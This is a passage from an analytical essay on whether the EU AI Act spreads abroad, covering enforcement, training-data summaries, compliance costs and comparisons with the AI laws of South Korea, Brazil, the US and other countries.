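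The strength of this effect depends on enforcement, which has only started. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, incidents at AI companies led to what Euronews called the rules' first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Uuk reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). If the Commission made either company change how it tests or secures a model, the change would probably reach that model's users everywhere.

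### Training-data summaries

Companies are unlikely to follow a rule abroad if they ignore it in the EU, and several of the largest developers failed to meet one of the Act's simplest duties for at least seven months. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of each model's training data, using the Commission's template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summary. Some companies had added a paragraph or two about training data to their other documentation, but the template requires much more.

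Even small teams could meet the duty. Blankvoort and colleagues graded five existing summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model. The Swiss AI project's summary for Apertus earned top marks throughout. Only Microsoft's summary, for its Phi model, failed. OpenAI and Google, which are among the richest companies in the industry, had not met the duty even though they had signed the full Code.

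Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large developers were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. That year ended on 2 August 2026, so the March survey does not cover how they have behaved since. The survey does show that the legal duty achieved little without a credible threat of punishment, as the theory would predict, since it treats regulatory capacity as a condition for the Brussels effect.

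If enforcement works, this rule should spread more easily than almost any other in the Act, because a summary published online for Europeans is available everywhere unless the developer deliberately blocks access. A novelist in Canada who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books, for example, could consult it.

### Compliance costs and products withheld from the EU

Critics in the US object that these rules cost American companies too much. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will bear most of the cost of complying because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use, while Chinese competitors with few European customers can spend the money they save on research and on expanding elsewhere.

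Nagrath's evidence on market share is strong. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath also points out that the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was running at about $13 billion a year. Its maximum fine would be nearly $20 billion for a prohibited practice, but about $8.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

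But a maximum fine is different from the cost of compliance, and Nagrath does not measure what any company has spent. There could be little to measure for high-risk systems, since those duties have not started. The market shares also suggest that American companies would lose a lot by leaving Europe. They support one premise of the Brussels effect, that the companies concerned are multinationals with many EU customers, as well as Siegmann and Anderljung's worry that the effect would constrain American firms more than Chinese ones.

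Some companies have held products back from the EU because they found its rules too costly, though the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. Apple announced in 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025. In September 2025 it launched live translation through AirPods outside the EU, and the feature reached the EU months later. Both times Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals.

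For Meta the obstacle was data protection. It paused the European launch of its Meta AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. The assistant launched in Europe in March 2025 with fewer features than the American version. Meta also withheld some of its openly available models from the EU. The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, bar people who live in the EU and companies based there from using these models, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. When Meta first withheld such a model in 2024, it complained of unpredictable regulation in Europe, and its main concern was again the use of Europeans' data for training.

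The Brussels Times article likewise describes American firms making Europe-specific versions in response to earlier EU digital laws, though it names no products. These cases support Engler's view that technology companies will treat Europe separately when it suits them. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, which was not the stated cause in Apple's or Meta's case. Separating Europe was also easier for Apple and Meta than it would be under a rule that forced early forking, which would require a second model. Apple could leave a feature switched off, and Meta could exclude European developers with a clause in its terms of use.

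## Do other governments copy the Act?

EU legislators had to fit the AI Act to the EU's limited powers, which makes it an awkward model for other countries. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it relied on its power to regulate the single market and wrote the Act largely as a product safety law. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this design protects rights poorly. Product safety law defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty lift, but some violations of rights are hard to quantify, and others result from many small intrusions that do little harm individually.

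Almada and Radu thought other governments were less likely than companies to adopt the Act's approach, because most can legislate on rights directly. They still expected the Act to have some influence, and saw a danger that countries copying it would also copy its weak protection of rights. The EU would then have spread its legal text at the expense of the values it meant to promote. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, adds that the Act depends on EU institutions and reflects political compromises specific to the EU. A country that copied the rules on conformity assessment, for example, would also need bodies to write the technical standards and, for some products, to carry out the checks.

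Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, thinks the Act is too much of a patchwork to copy, because it combines product safety audits, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. According to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, even EU lawyers struggle to interpret it. Bologa found only two countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks, and both bills were stuck. Peru had already passed laws that echoed the Act. Bologa thinks the cost of complying before a product goes on sale also pushes governments towards lighter rules for particular sectors.

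Many governments now want AI industries of their own. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that they want models trained on their own languages and cultures, domestic AI companies worth over a billion dollars, and control over their data. These governments have a reason to spare such companies the cost of EU-style rules. Poorer countries may also struggle to enforce such rules, a concern that Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report among critics of the Brussels effect. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that laws modelled on the GDPR have already held back innovation in these countries.

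All of this makes a wholesale copy unlikely, but a government can copy only one part of the Act, so a fair test compares individual features. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the Act will become a global standard, yet thinks other countries may well copy its bans, which are among its few specific rules. Almada and Radu also point out that countries short of technical expertise may leave the complexity to the EU and adopt its rules.

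### South Korea and Brazil

| | AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Senate approval in December 2024; no vote in the lower house by late August 2026 |
| Risk categories | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties and the rest | "High-impact" systems, with separate duties for generative AI and very large models | Excessive, high, medium and low |
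| Bans | Nine practices | None | "Excessive-risk" systems, such as those that predict crimes or attack targets without human intervention |
| Checks before sale | Conformity assessment, which most providers of listed systems carry out themselves | Risk review; outside certification is optional | Impact assessment for high-risk systems |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million |

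According to Bologa, South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy checks before sale. Korean officials mostly enforce the law after a system is on the market, when they can demand changes or impose fines. The highest fine is less than a thousandth of the EU's, and the government has said it will not impose any for at least the first year. The law also comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies, which fits Mok's point about national industries.

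The EU requires a conformity assessment before sale, and South Korea does not. Bologa stresses that South Korea requires no third-party audit, but that difference is smaller, because the AI Act requires none for most of the uses it lists.

South Korea comes closer to the EU on general-purpose models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with 19 countries and territories that have no developer at the technical frontier. Of the 19, only South Korea had, of its own accord, imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Like the EU, it uses a threshold of computing power to decide which models face extra duties, and lets the authorities designate others. But its AI law has no system for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies have one under voluntary guidelines from their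 regulator.

Brazil's bill resembles the AI Act more closely. Vilela describes four levels of risk, the highest of which is banned, and Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explains that the classification depends on a system's effect on human life and fundamental rights. The bill would also give people rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) presents the bill as an attempt to take the EU's framework and strengthen its protection of rights. If the bill passes in that form, Brazil will have borrowed from the Act while correcting the weak protection of rights that Almada and Radu feared would spread with it.

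Brazil's AI bill has made slow progress since the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. A companion bill from the government would create a national system for regulating AI, as Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported in May. The following month the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that the Chamber was still working on the text and first needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate's agreement matters because a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back there. On 25 August, during Brazil's election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur, the member responsible for its text. Industry lobbying had already weakened some of the high-risk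 rules, according to Bologa.

### Other countries

| Country | Position in 2026 | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | No general AI law; the government's bill lapsed in January 2025 | The bill was similar in approach |
| Peru | A 2023 law, with detailed rules from 2025 | Considerable: prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Vietnam | AI law in force since March 2026 | Considerable: risk levels, and conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
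| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since January 2026 | Considerable: risk levels and several of the same bans |
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no penalties | Slight |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; existing regulators apply their own rules and guidance | Slight |
| Switzerland | Plans to amend existing laws to apply a Council of Europe treaty | Slight, by choice |
| China | No general AI law; binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI | Slight |
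| Norway | Incorporating the AI Act into national law | Near-complete, because of its ties to the EU |

Norway is weak evidence of voluntary copying because, as a member of the European Economic Area, it adopts much of the EU's product law in return for taking part in the single market. Canada's bill, which Bologa described as still under discussion, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan are harder for the sceptics to explain. Both adopted general AI laws in late 2025 that share more than vocabulary with the AI Act. Vietnam requires an assessment of high-risk systems before use. Kazakhstan bans social scoring, manipulation that people are not aware of, and emotion recognition without consent. Both countries are small markets for most AI companies, but a de jure effect does not depend on market size. They also illustrate the worry about exporting legal text without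 the values behind it, since their courts and regulators are much less independent of the government than the EU's.

China has largely developed its own AI policy instead of copying the Act. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a consistent policy of strong state control since 2017.

Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on general-purpose models and found that most of the jurisdictions they studied discuss the same subjects as the EU, such as assessing risks and testing models, but only 22% of the provisions are binding. At the end of July 2026, no jurisdiction in the study outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models or report serious incidents. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess risks, but none had passed. South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

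Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also left out the United States and China. Because they concentrated on general-purpose AI, their results provide little evidence about the high-risk requirements, the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung thought other governments were most likely to copy.

### The United States

In 2024 Colorado passed the American law closest to the AI Act. It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Almada notes that US lawyers have described it as influenced by the EU. But Colorado's legislators tried repeatedly to rewrite it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

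California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, draws less on EU rules. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the AI Act and its Code of Practice do, but leading companies had written such frameworks before California or the EU required them. The law also relies on concepts of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" that have no direct counterpart in the AI Act, according to work that Schwab and colleagues cite. The clearest case of copying here is between two American states. New York followed with its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its governor negotiated changes to bring it closer to California's.

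Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* contrasts that vote with the White House's continued push for light regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. In June 2026 FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* reported that federal efforts had stalled and left a patchwork of state rules.

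The US has also used trade policy against foreign digital rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump threatened tariffs in response to taxes and regulations that single out American technology companies, and listed the EU's rules among his concerns. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In November, South Korea promised in a joint statement with the US that its digital rules, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American firms. These disputes did not concern AI laws, but they make it riskier for a government to copy a European law that falls mainly on American companies. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the EU would use trade to spread its rules, and since 2025 trade pressure has worked mainly against their spread.

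### Standards and treaties

EU rules can also influence foreign law through technical standards. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to use international standards in their regulations unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. For example, if European experts persuade an international body to adopt their approach to testing AI, countries that never considered the AI Act may end up following part of it.

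Claussen (2026), in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, summarises a study by Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss that measured European influence on African standards in two other industries, using the notices that governments send to the WTO about their technical rules. For telecoms equipment, more than half of the notices involved variations on international standards and 34% involved African ones. For construction materials, 42% involved African standards and 26% European ones. Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU has more influence than China in these industries. But governments have to send a notice when they depart from an international standard, so the figures could miss cases where they adopt one. The figures also miss influence inside the international bodies, where Claussen suggests the US may be stronger.

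On AI, the EU both influences others and is influenced by them. Crum thinks it is better described by "experimentalist governance", a theory in which governments facing an uncertain problem try different approaches, watch each other's results and borrow what works. Crum points to the ties between European and international standards bodies, and to the AI companies that bring experience from other markets when they help write codes of practice. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also moved before the EU, publishing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations, in December 2023. European bodies then began a separate quality management standard for the Act, because the international one was not designed around a product's risks to health, safety and rights. Countries that adopt the ISO standard are therefore not necessarily following the EU.

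The EU has also pursued influence by treaty. In November 2022 its member states authorised the Commission to negotiate a Council of Europe convention on AI, and a draft of the Commission's instructions called for a text fully compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu distinguish this from a Brussels effect because it relies on diplomacy instead of the market. They also feared that the EU would weaken a treaty that could have made up for the Act's gaps on rights. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It uses the OECD's definition of AI, and Switzerland has chosen it over the AI Act as the basis for Swiss reforms.

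### How to tell copying from coincidence

A law can resemble the AI Act without copying it, partly because legislators draw on the same ideas. Almada's example is the Act's definition of an AI system, which came from the OECD. If a foreign law has the same definition, its drafters may also have taken it from the OECD.

Similar text is the best evidence of copying when it is distinctive. A ban on social scoring alone is weak evidence, because UNESCO recommended against the practice in 2021. Kazakhstan's combination of bans on social scoring, hidden manipulation and emotion recognition is stronger evidence, because it matches several items on the EU's list. Small details can also suggest a source other than the EU. South Korea's threshold for very large models is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is ten times the EU's figure but the same as the one in California's law and in an order that President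 Biden issued in October 2023, before the EU had agreed the final Act.

Drafting records can show where a provision came from. Correio Braziliense (2025) traces the Brazilian Senate's text to a draft by a commission of jurists and to parts of seven other bills, one of which the Chamber had already passed. That bill dates from 2020, before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, so the draft cannot have prompted Brazil's first attempt to regulate AI. The jurists worked in 2022, when they could study the EU's draft, and the risk levels in the Senate's text were more plausibly borrowed. The text's highest fine follows the formula in Brazil's 2018 data protection law. That law set lower fines than the GDPR but was modelled on it, so even this domestic precedent may reflect earlier European influence.

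The Act cannot have influenced bills that came before it, such as Brazil's 2020 bill, but it did not necessarily influence those that came later. Many governments began drafting AI laws after ChatGPT appeared, and would probably have done so without the EU.

### Has the EU's delay made others wait?

Some analysts expected the EU to lose influence by retreating from its original timetable. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility in setting norms. In India, the Takshashila Institution's 2025 paper *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* described the Commission's strategy for promoting AI adoption as a possible change of direction on regulation.

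However, there is no well-documented case of a government citing the postponement of the high-risk rules as its reason to wait. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, three months after Colorado delayed its own law. Motta attributed Brazil's delay to unfinished drafting and the need for a deal with the Senate. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law three weeks after the Commission's proposal. The postponement may still matter to more cautious governments, because any that want to see how the EU's high-risk rules work before copying them will have to wait until at least December 2027.
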